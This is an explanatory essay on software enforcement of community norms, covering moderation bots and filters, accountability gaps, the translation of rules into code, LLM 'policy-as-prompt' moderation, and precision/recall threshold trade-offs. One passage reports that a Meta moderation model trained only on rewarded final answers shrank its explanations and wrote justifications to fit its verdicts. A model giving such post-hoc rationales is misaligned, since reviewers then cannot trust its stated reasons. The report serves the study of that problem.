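# Automated enforcement of social norms and the problem of accountability

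## What it means to hand the enforcement of a norm to software

Automated enforcement of social norms is the use of software to detect breaches of a group's shared expectations about behaviour, impose consequences for them, or both, without a person deciding each case. Most of it happens online. On Wikipedia, programs called bots undo edits that look like vandalism. On the chat service Discord, filters can block a message before anyone else reads it, and the large social networks use machine-learning models to delete posts and close accounts. None of this is recent. In a chapter of Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011), R. Stuart Geiger reported that bots made about 16% of all edits to the English-language Wikipedia. On the page where editors report vandals so that administrators can ban them, bots made about half of the edits, and people using semi-automated tools made another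 30%.

Software that enforces a norm does work that the members of a group would otherwise do themselves or leave undone. Whether this is worthwhile depends a lot on what the members were doing before and who is accountable when the software gets a case wrong.

### Norms, rules and laws

A social norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group should behave, upheld by the members' own approval and disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) compares a system of norms to a grammar because it specifies what is acceptable in a group and nobody designed it. Of the accounts it covers, Cristina Bicchieri's is probably the most useful here. On her view, people prefer to comply with a norm on condition that they believe others follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's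 teeth is not a social norm on this account, although nearly everyone does it, because people would continue whatever they believed about their neighbours. These beliefs can be mistaken. In research from 1972, all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

Laws, norms and platform rules differ in who enforces them. A government makes a law and punishes the people who break it. If anyone punishes a person for breaking a norm, it is the community. A company or a team of volunteer moderators writes a platform's rules, enforces them through control over accounts and posts without involving a court, and can rewrite them at any time. Nobody can rewrite a norm at will. Ryan Muldoon, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that norms are an awkward form of regulation because there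 is no simple way to change one on purpose, as there is with a law or an institution's rule.

A written rule can stop matching the norm behind it. A group of friends may come to enjoy swearing at one another while a filter that somebody set up two years earlier keeps blocking the words.

### How people enforce norms

People who see someone break a norm can say something to the offender, complain to someone else, avoid the offender in future, or let it go. Letting it go is very common, at least for small things. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) gave 314 adults in Quebec short descriptions of people breaking norms, such as a parent swearing at the children's daycare, and asked what they would do. Participants chose to do nothing in about 73% of cases, to talk about the person behind their back in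 12%, to make a derogatory remark in 10%, and to avoid the person in 5%.

People appear less forgiving in diary studies. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch adults recorded the breaches of norms they came across over two weeks. They told someone else about the behaviour in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided the offender in 34.8%, sometimes doing more than one.

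The two sets of figures are less contradictory than they look. The Dutch participants recorded conduct they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper, so the diaries mostly left out trivial breaches. The Quebec participants had to react to whatever the researchers showed them and could pick only one response. They were also imagining their reactions, and 293 of the 314 were women. The rate at which people let breaches pass probably varies, and seems to be high for petty breaches and much lower for conduct that people find worth remembering in the evening.

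The diaries also show that people confronted offenders more often when they were the victims, had more power than the offender, or valued the offender more. When the breach was more serious, they confronted offenders somewhat less often and turned to gossip and avoidance instead, which Molho and colleagues attribute to the risk of retaliation. One attraction of software is that a moderator who is afraid of a particular member can use a filter to enforce the norm instead of confronting that member personally.

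Groups also have informal rules, which researchers call metanorms, about whether and how to punish a breach. These vary by country. A survey of 22,863 people, *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, found that gossip was more acceptable in countries where physical confrontation and ostracism were less acceptable. Drawing on the same line of research, Désilets and colleagues note that Canadians and Americans generally think it more appropriate to do nothing than to punish, while people in 26 of the 57 countries favour a verbal confrontation.

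Somebody who punishes too harshly, or in the wrong way, risks disapproval in turn. People also learn metanorms by watching others. After seeing a series of strangers mostly favour one punishment, the Quebec participants chose it more often themselves, even for breaches the strangers had not reacted to. When a filter blocks a message before it appears, other members don't see anyone respond to it.

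### Code as a regulator

The standard vocabulary for what software adds comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) describes four constraints on what people do: law, norms, markets and architecture. Law works through a government's threat of punishment. Norms also work through punishment after the fact, but by the community, and through the habits of people who have internalized them. Markets work through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, including what others have built. A wall, for example, limits snooping because nobody can see through it. Architecture also differs from law and norms in timing, since a brick wall stops a person immediately and nobody has to impose a penalty later.

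Online, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine what users can do. A site may require a password or allow anonymous access, and it may or may not allow encryption. Lessig claimed that these design decisions regulate behaviour as surely as statutes do. The old internet also had norms. In one of his examples, someone who brought up politics in a knitting newsgroup could expect a stream of abuse.

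The four constraints can also work through one another. A government that wants people to smoke less can ban smoking, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that make smoking less respectable, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. Which constraint works best depends on the setting. Lessig thought that norms might be the best regulator in a small, close-knit community, and that law or markets might become second-best substitutes as the community loosened. Platforms where millions of strangers meet are very loose communities, which partly explains why their owners use code.

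Automated enforcement of a norm combines two of Lessig's categories, since the content comes from the norm and the force comes from the code. It is easy to mistake this combination for a neutral technical feature. Lessig argues in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay for general readers, that people will decide how code regulates in any case, because people write it. It remains open whether anyone besides the programmers has a say.

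The French sociologist Bruno Latour explored the same idea through a simpler device, the speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. A university that wants drivers to slow down on campus can install one instead of posting an officer by the road. Latour called handing a task to a device "delegation" and observed that the task usually changes in the process. The drivers' behavior looks the same either way, but they ideally slow down for an officer or a sign to avoid endangering students, whereas they slow down for a speed bump to protect their car's suspension.

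A speed bump and a police officer differ in how they affect unusual vehicles. Geiger, retelling the example in Lovink and Tkacz, points out that the bump slows reckless teenagers and ambulances on call alike. An officer would wave the ambulance through, using discretion, which is the freedom to overlook, excuse or soften the response to a breach. A speed bump allows no discretion. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* also uses speed bumps and ambulances to explain Lessig's concept of architecture: a posted limit of 25 miles an hour asks drivers to slow down, while bumps might make them comply, but people could die if the bumps delay ambulances.

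Latour held that people can still argue with a speed bump, because the engineers, administrators and lawmakers who produced it can still be found. Geiger goes further and suggests that negotiating over a bump may be easier than negotiating with a police officer, particularly where a city's public works department is more open to outside influence than its police. Instead of a driver pleading for one exception at the roadside, residents can go to an office and have the bump lowered for everyone.

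This is a good point, but it depends heavily on someone being available to hear complaints. On Wikipedia, someone sometimes is. The operator of HagermanBot, which added signatures to comments that editors had left unsigned, agreed to an opt-out list within a week of the bot's launch. But even if complaints are heard, a meeting next month cannot help an injured driver who is in an ambulance now.

### Blocking, punishing and flagging

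Code that enforces norms comes in three kinds, which differ in how much they leave people to decide. Some code makes an act impossible. Some lets the act happen and punishes or undoes it afterwards. Some only flags the act for a person, who decides what to do.

Discord's moderation tool, AutoMod, can block a message that contains a listed word, stop its sender from talking for a while, and alert the moderators. The people who run a server (Discord's word for a community's own set of chat channels) choose which of these it does. Wikipedia's bots tend to specialise. AntiVandalBot, which was running in 2006, reviewed edits as people made them and reversed those its algorithms classed as blatant vandalism or spam. 3RRBot looks for editors who have reversed other people's changes to one article more than three times in 24 hours, which a Wikipedia policy forbids, and reports them to administrators.

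A word list doesn't make an insult strictly impossible to post, because each entry blocks only one string of letters and a determined member will respell the insult. Discord expects this and lets moderators add a wildcard character to catch variants, but the wildcard also catches innocent words that contain the same letters. Flagging has a different weakness, which is that the administrator has full discretion over only the cases the program selects.

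### From the norm to the appeal

An automated system for enforcing a norm is easier to examine as a chain, in which each link takes its material from the one before:

1. The members of a group share a norm.
2. Someone turns it into a written rule, in words or in code.
3. Software detects what looks like a breach.
4. A sanction follows, such as a deleted post or a suspended account.
5. The person on the receiving end gets notice of it, perhaps with a reason.
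6. That person can appeal, which means asking someone with the power to reverse the decision to look at it again.
7. Whoever is in charge revises the rule in the light of the cases it has produced.

Suppose a Discord server for amateur astronomers has a norm against belittling beginners. A moderator turns the norm into a custom list of forbidden words that includes "idiot". When a member types that only an idiot would buy that telescope, the filter blocks the message and stops the member from posting for a while. The member gets a notice that no one else can see, with up to 150 characters of the moderator's own text, and an alert showing who wrote what, and where, goes to a private channel. The button for reporting a wrong match is on that alert, which the member can't see, so a member who wants to object has to find a moderator and ask. The moderator may then take the word off the list,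 perhaps because it has also caused a false positive, in which an innocent person is treated as an offender, such as a beginner silenced for writing "I felt like an idiot when I found the lens cap still on".

### Who has to answer, link by link

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens defined it narrowly enough to check for. An actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

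The definition includes possible consequences because, Bovens argued, an explanation without them is only information that somebody chose to hand over. The consequences can be quite mild. He avoided the word "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are still good at getting people redress. He also excluded transparency and consultation, which often pass for accountability. Transparency gives a forum material to work with, but no forum has to look at it. Consultation happens before a decision and doesn't require anyone to justify past conduct.

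Ordinary enforcement between people often roughly meets these conditions. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, the distinctive feature of norms is that they make people accountable to one another. The rude astronomer has to answer to the group, and so does the member who tells him off, because the others can ask whether the rebuke was necessary and think less of her if it was not. When a filter tells him off instead, the astronomer is still answerable, but it is no longer obvious who else is.

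The norm has no author, so nobody has to justify it. That is mostly harmless while members remain free to argue about it or ignore it. The written rule does have authors, who in the astronomers' case are moderators whom members can probably reach. However, Discord always exempts administrators from the filters, so the rule is never enforced against the people in charge. Discord also offers ready-made lists of insults and slurs, and keeps the words unpublished so that people cannot plan around them. This is a sensible precaution against trolls, but it also means that members cannot read the lists and question what is on them.

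When software detects violations, it becomes unclear which actor is accountable. A filter cannot owe anyone a justification, so that duty has to fall on someone behind it. With Discord's machine-learned spam filter, that could be at least the moderators who switched it on or the company that trained it, and each can say the other is responsible. Philosophers have theories about whether such cases leave a gap in responsibility. After detection, the sanction takes effect before any forum has seen the case.

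Even prompt notice can fall short, because it may tell someone that a message was blocked without explaining why it deserved to be. An appeal should supply the forum, but if the moderators who wrote the list are also the only people who hear complaints about it, the actor and the forum are the same people, and they face no consequences for an unconvincing answer. Discord invites moderators to report mistakes and uses the reports to refine its filters. This may well improve the filters, but in Bovens's terms it is closer to consultation than to accountability, because nobody has to justify the original decision.

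## Turning a norm into a rule that a machine can apply

When software enforces a rule, it can be hard to say who wrote the rule and should therefore be held responsible for it. Lawmakers or moderators choose the words, and then a programmer has to settle everything the words left open, often without thinking of this as writing rules.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit should be about the simplest rule to automate, since it is already a number. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this with 52 third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the students received speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a second dataset with realistic speed limits. They had two weeks to write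 a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets.

The students worked separately. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", while another worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The researchers also explained the specification aloud.

All the programs processed data from the same hour-long drive. They issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post about the experiment.

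The researchers attribute this to assumptions the students had to make. For example, a speed limit doesn't specify whether continuous speeding is one offence or many, or whether speeding for longer is worse. Suppose a car records its speed once a second, and the driver spends two minutes at 58 miles an hour where the limit is 55. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 120 tickets. A program that groups consecutive readings issues one, or two if the driver slows to 55 for a second in the middle. A program that allows a tolerance of five miles an hour issues none. A programmer who wrote any of these could reasonably say that they had implemented the limit.

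Deciding how much speeding to tolerate was hard. Most police officers let drivers go 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit, and some students who had implemented the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. On hilly ground, the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set at the limit, so a program with no tolerance would ticket a driver who was trying hard to comply.

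The range from none to one per reading probably overstates how much programmers with the same brief would disagree, because the researchers gave different groups different briefs. The students also had no legal training, and a real traffic authority would presumably test a program before using it to fine anyone. A careful specification would narrow the range, but whoever writes it would still be making a rule when deciding whether two minutes of speeding is one offence or 120. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers similarly warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors, because details that look minor need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

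Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes on condition of a backdoor exemption.

Experienced lawmakers leave gaps too. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) examines Italy's electoral law using data from the 2022 general election. It finds that the law's text does not fully determine the algorithm for counting votes and that the choice of algorithm changes who gets into parliament. The study traces each affected seat to a named person.

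Translating a rule into code can be useful because it exposes such gaps. The same study describes an early project in which Sergot and colleagues rewrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program and exposed imprecisions in the text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, promotes the idea that governments should publish an official machine-readable version of their rules, so that programmers don't each have to interpret the text themselves. Finding a gap only helps if whoever finds it reports it to the people responsible for the rule. A programmer with two weeks to finish may well just pick an answer, which can then go unnoticed for years. At the conference where the researchers presented the experiment, the law professor Harry Surden pointed out that the American tax program TurboTax contains many such judgements, which the tax authorities accept more or less without question.

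### How code differs from a rule that people read

*Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) argued that Lessig was only partly right to treat code as a kind of architecture. Like a wall, software is immediate, in that it stops conduct on the spot, and automated, in that nobody makes further decisions once a programmer has set it going. But software is closer to law in being plastic, meaning that programmers can build almost any system they can describe precisely. Unlike a speed bump, a program can exempt ambulances, or only ambulances on call at night.

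Grimmelmann derived four consequences from these features. The most important one here draws on the legal distinction between rules, in a narrow sense, and standards. "Drive no faster than 55" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves much of the judgement to the person applying it. He claimed that software lies at the extreme rule-bound end. A moderator can work out what "be civil" means when a strange case comes along, but the writer of a conventional program must define it in advance.

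Leniency must also be specified in advance. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that an algorithm's designers must make all contextual decisions beforehand. Red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but a driver who swerves around a child gets an exception only if the designers thought of that case and had a way to detect it.

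The other three consequences arise once the rule is running. First, people may have no reasonable way to find out what is permitted, and even experts may be unable to explain why a program acted as it did. Second, nobody can ignore a software rule. Many legal rules matter only when someone invokes them, but a program applies its rule every time, and people can at most try to undo the result. Third, software is fragile. Hackers can use it for their own purposes, and because no person reviews the decisions, a mistake can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

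Immediacy fits less well than the other features, since a lot of moderation software deletes posts after other people have seen them. But Grimmelmann still seems right to decide when to use software by asking whether these features help or hinder the goal. He thought software was well suited to running online auctions, which have simple rules that everybody understands, and badly suited to restricting how people share digital music and films. Civility is much harder to reduce to such rules, because members of a forum often disagree about what it requires and excuse a great deal depending on who is speaking to whom.

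TURNING a norm into code also merges roles that are normally separate. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) quotes the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, who wrote that law in the form of code ends up "collapsing the distance between legislator, executive and court". A judge can correct a police officer's misreading of a statute by going back to the text, but when a programmer misreads it, the machine enforces the misreading. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) adds that code is always more specific than the provision it implements, which gives developers the power, wanted or not, to build in their own interpretation.

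### "Be civil" as a list of words

Reddit consists of many separate forums called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. In a subreddit about novels, for example, members might expect each other to be civil, and the moderators might want help enforcing that.

The usual tool is AutoModerator, a program that Reddit's moderators configure with rules of their own. Each rule contains a condition and an action. A civility rule could look like this:

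```
type: comment
body (includes-word): ["idiot", "moron", "shut up"]
action: filter
action_reason: "Possible incivility"
```

This works much like Discord's word filter, except that it removes any comment containing a listed word and queues it for a moderator, who can approve the comment or leave it down.

In a forum about novels, this rule soon removes a comment from someone who has just finished Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. A moderator can fix that by exempting the word "idiot" after "the", but the new version allows "ignore the idiot above me". Neither version catches "it must be lovely to read without all that thinking", which most members would find much ruder than "shut up, I'm only on chapter three".

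The moderator who makes these repairs decides, string by string, what civility means in the forum. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit's review queue, lists rule-writing and configuring automated tools as separate parts of a moderator's work. In practice the two overlap, but members can argue about a posted rule much more easily than about a configuration file.

For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) served as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), Jhaver pursued the study partly because he had spent years scrolling through offensive posts and wondered whether AutoModerator could spare moderators some of the time and mental strain. The study found that moderators relied heavily on the program and that it helped, but people still had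 to correct its mistakes. Jhaver and colleagues concluded that moderators needed tools for auditing how their rules performed, a place to share them, and a better division of labour between people and software.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, but a larger study suggests the same pattern. *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance* used data from 156 subreddits and found that human moderators did more to manage their communities after machines took over some of their work. The study was testing the worry that volunteers would contribute less.

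Counting correct removals may miss part of what AutoModerator does. Wright (2022), in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, notes that much of the research treats moderation as a series of decisions and judges algorithms by their accuracy. Even a word list that made no mistakes could change who moderates, because a volunteer who is good at calming people down may be bad at writing search patterns.

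### "Be civil" as a set of labelled examples

A classifier is a model that learns from examples to score how likely an item is to break a rule. Building one requires a definition and people to apply it, rather than a list of words. Moderators might define an uncivil comment as one that "insults, mocks or demeans another person." Labellers then read thousands of comments and mark each as civil or uncivil. The model learns which features of a comment go with each label and uses them to score new comments. Someone chooses a threshold, and the software acts on any comment that scores above it.

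A trained classifier can catch "it must be lovely to read without all that thinking" if the labellers marked enough similar remarks as uncivil. But it will also reproduce their mistakes. Suppose one member recommends a sad novel to an old friend, who writes back a week later, "You monster. You told me the dog lives." A labeller who sees only those two sentences may well mark them as an insult. If labellers do this regularly, the classifier will learn to penalise friendly teasing, even though nobody decided that it should.

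So the rule that a classifier applies comes from the definition, how labellers interpret it, and which comments they label. Changing any of these takes time. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold. A volunteer forum could not afford this, and even at Meta a norm might change before the labels are updated.

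### "Be civil" as an instruction

With a large language model, an operator can skip most of the labelling. The operator gives the model the written rules as instructions and asks it to judge each case by them. Palla and colleagues set out this approach, known as policy-as-prompt, in a 2025 paper of the same name. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of freely downloadable models released the same year, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a judgement with its reasoning.

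Liu and colleagues write the input as three pieces of text joined together: an instruction, a policy and the content. For the forum about novels, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A moderator writes the instruction, such as "Decide whether this comment breaks the forum's civility rule."
2. The moderator adds the policy: "Members may criticise books, authors and arguments as harshly as they like. They may not insult or belittle another member. Friendly teasing is allowed."
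3. When someone posts a comment, software attaches it to the prompt with whatever background the operator has chosen. Meta's sample prompt includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts.
4. The model works through the policy and produces an answer in a fixed format, for example "true" or "false" for each part of the policy.
5. Software converts the answer into an action. In Meta's version, it compares the model's probability that the content breaks the policy with a threshold.
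6. If the results are bad, the moderator edits the wording and the next comment gets the new policy.

The last step is the main practical advantage, because a moderator who notices that the model keeps removing friendly teasing can add a sentence about it in a minute, without collecting new labels.

The model can still get an easy case wrong if it lacks context. Suppose a member mentions that she left school at fifteen, and another replies, "That explains a lot." If the software sends the model only the reply, the text contains no sign of an insult. Sending the whole thread would fix this case, but somebody then has to decide how much of each conversation to include and pay for the extra processing. That choice is part of the rule, even though it isn't written in the policy.

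Policy-as-prompt also changes Grimmelmann's account, because a machine can now apply a standard such as "belittle" without anyone spelling it out as precise conditions. The model fills the gaps in the text when it makes a judgement, drawing on training that the moderators did not carry out and mostly cannot inspect. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) calls the difference between how people and computers interpret texts the fundamental theoretical question of its field. The question is a practical one for moderators, because the model may not interpret "belittle" as members do.

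Meta has supplemented prompts with further training. Liu and colleagues argue that prompting has trouble with policies that have many severity levels and exceptions, so they trained their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. Models trained this way on a few hundred labelled examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on tens of thousands. This method needs fewer labels, but the people who label those few hundred examples still shape the rule.

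When the researchers trained a model by rewarding only correct final answers, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly produced justifications to fit the answer instead of reasoning from the policy. A fluent explanation that mentions the right paragraph of the policy is therefore weak evidence that the paragraph determined the decision.

### Instructions and examples on Bluesky

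How much should an operator write in the policy? Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this with posts from the social network Bluesky. They assembled 4,000 posts in four equal sets:

- posts drawn at random;
- posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful;
- posts that closely resembled those but that Bluesky had left alone;
- posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets, which they expected to be harmless.

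Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team then asked a range of models that can read text and images to judge the posts against the same policy.

The researchers divided the policy into three parts. The labels and their definitions (242 words) cover what to look for, including "rude", "threat" and "porn". The rationale (1,574 words) gives the principles behind the policy. The detailed rules (1,198 words) explain how to apply the labels and when to make exceptions. Each model judged the posts using four combinations of these parts: labels alone, labels with rationale, labels with detailed rules, and all three together.

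With labels alone, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and improved the models' scores by up to 25%. Adding the rationale also helped, though less consistently, and most clearly for the Qwen models. Models given all three parts flagged slightly more than those given only labels and detailed rules. Models appear to interpret a bare word like "rude" broadly, and much of the reduction in flagging appears to come from exceptions. However, most posts are easy cases, and 95 to 96% of a given model's decisions stayed the same whichever instructions it had.

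The detailed rules in the study were partly a substitute for Bluesky's actual rules. Bluesky automates six of its labels through a company called Hive, and the researchers could use Hive's rules. But human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules they follow. The study is therefore more reliable on nudity than on civility.

The researchers also tried replacing the written policy with precedents, which they compare to common law, where judges look to earlier rulings. Their best version gave the model ten typical posts for each label, taken from Bluesky's past decisions, along with ten safe posts. The table gives the results on the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the annotators also considered unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe posts that the system flagged, and F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

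| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Full written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | Full written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Bluesky's own system | Its normal process | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

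Gemini 3.5 with the written policy scored nearly three times as high as Bluesky's own system. Bluesky's system missed almost all the unsafe posts, but the annotators agreed with every flag it raised, while they disagreed with nearly half of Gemini's. An operator who cares most about not punishing innocent people could reasonably prefer Bluesky's system despite its lower score. The number of unsafe posts is also small. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, or about 27 in 1,000, so each one a system catches or misses changes its recall by about four percentage points.

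The posts that resembled moderated ones are more informative because many more of them were unsafe. The annotators thought that 34.6% of them broke the policy. With the full written policy, the four main models reached F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.83 on this set. Bluesky necessarily scored zero because the researchers had picked only posts that it had not labelled. With the same policy, none of the four models flagged any post from the verified organisations.

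Gemini did about equally well with written rules and with examples, so the argument for written rules is largely about speed and cost. Examples made Gemma 4 about six and a half times slower, because it had to process dozens of extra posts and images for every decision, and they multiplied the cost by 2.7 for Gemini and by 32 for GPT-5.6. Examples also carry over mistakes from the earlier decisions. The annotators judged that about one in six of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. Using the past cases most similar to the new post as examples worked much worse than using typical ones and led models to call too many posts rude.

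Training a model on a fixed set of rules made it harder to switch to different ones. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, had an F1 score of 0.14 on the random posts with its built-in categories. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised the score to 0.24, but the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. A ready-made safety model may therefore keep enforcing much of its maker's policy, whatever a community writes in the prompt.

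General-purpose models also differ in how they apply the same policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared Gemma 4 with Qwen 3.5 when both had the complete policy. The two usually agreed, but Qwen often labelled posts safe that Gemma had labelled rude. When the researchers asked for supporting passages, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions. These citations may be justifications after the fact, like those that Liu and colleagues observed at Meta, but the labels still differed. A comment such as "your reading of this novel would embarrass a child" both attacks an argument and belittles a member, and whether it stays up could depend on which model the moderators installed.

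There may be no correct answer for the models to give. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the models disagreed and independently chose the decision they preferred. When one model had labeled a case rude and the other had labeled it safe, the researchers made the same choice only 40% of the time.

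## How violations are detected, and how errors are distributed

Models given the same policy often disagree about borderline comments, and so do people. An operator who lets software act on its own therefore has to decide how likely a violation must be before the software acts.

### Scores and thresholds

Lowering the threshold raises recall, because the software catches more violations, but it usually lowers precision, because a larger share of the comments it flags are acceptable. A better model reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it as long as some acceptable comments score higher than some violations.

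Suppose a large forum receives 1,000,000 comments, and 10,000 of them (1%) break a rule. A classifier catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000 comments. It therefore makes 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones, so its recall is 90% but its precision is only about 48%.

The operator then raises the threshold, and the classifier now catches 50% of the breaches and flags 0.05% of the innocent comments. That means it flags 5,000 breaches and 495 innocent comments. Precision rises to 91%, but 5,000 breaches stay up instead of 1,000.

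Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier's performance when violations are this rare. At the lower threshold, the classifier classifies 98.9% of comments correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

### What a mistake costs

The better threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let C_FP be the harm from a wrongful sanction (a false positive), C_FN the harm from a missed breach (a false negative), and p the probability that a particular comment breaks the rule.

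If the software acts on the comment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the comment alone, it makes a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the software should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

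If moderators think deleting an innocent comment is four times as bad as leaving up an insult, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If they think missing a death threat is 19 times as bad as deleting a harmless comment, the threshold for threats is 1/20, or 0.05. Wrongly closing someone's account is worse than wrongly deleting one comment, so it calls for a higher threshold.

In the forum example, the stricter setting avoids 9,405 wrongful flags but misses 4,000 more breaches than the other setting. By the same reasoning, it is better unless a missed breach is more than about 2.35 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

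The formula works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of comments with a score of 0.8 really break the rule. Calibration is difficult for language models that reason before they answer, because their reasoning has usually stated the conclusion by the time they produce a verdict. Liu and colleagues found that the scores of Meta's models bunched towards the two extremes, so moving the threshold does little to separate doubtful cases from clear ones. One of their remedies was to have the model answer the same question many times and combine the results.

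How many deleted jokes are as bad as one surviving insult is a value judgement that the data cannot settle, and the person who made the joke may well disagree with the target of the insult. Engineers often end up making this judgement because it looks like a technical setting. Liu and colleagues describe the threshold as a number that a team calibrates on test data to meet a target for precision, recall or cost. Whoever picks that target decides how many deleted jokes to accept in order to remove more insults.

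Operators who buy moderation from another company may not know what threshold they are using. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inferred the thresholds of two commercial services by comparing their scores with their yes-or-no verdicts. They got 0.629 for Mistral's service and 0.40 for OpenAI's, and found little documentation of how either company chose its threshold.

Mistral's and OpenAI's scores are probably not on comparable scales. Mistral's service gave the researchers' hateful test sentences an average score of 0.943, far higher than OpenAI's did, so it may well flag more despite its higher threshold. If both services' scores were calibrated probabilities, Mistral's threshold would imply that a wrongful flag is 1.7 times as bad as a miss, and OpenAI's would imply that a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

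An operator can also use more than one threshold, as Facebook has done for hiding and deleting comments. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) notes that platforms can allow an item, flag it, remove it or send it to a human reviewer, and that they often have too few reviewers to check everything. A model that does well on benchmarks may still behave badly once its scores trigger these actions.

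### Hate speech on Twitter

Real breaches can be much rarer than 1%. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million posted publicly during 24 hours in September 2022. Three native speakers judged each one against Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

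At that rate, the classifier from the forum example would be much less precise. Among a million tweets, it would catch 2,610 of the 2,900 hateful ones and wrongly flag 9,971 others, so only about one flag in five would be right. Even at the stricter setting, precision would fall from 91% to 74%.

Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers, choosing the best one for each language, and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. They also tried GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which caught a large share of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, but when Majumdar and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 on random Bluesky posts, it was wrong about nearly half of those it flagged.

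Many of the tweets wrongly flagged on Twitter were merely offensive. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate instead of expressing it. Some of this difficulty comes from the rule itself, since the human annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

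The scores were much more useful for deciding which tweets people should review first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the top 3.2% of scores. For a million tweets, that top group would contain 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. Deleting the whole group would be absurd, since about 95% of it is innocent, but moderators could find half of the hateful tweets by reading only that group.

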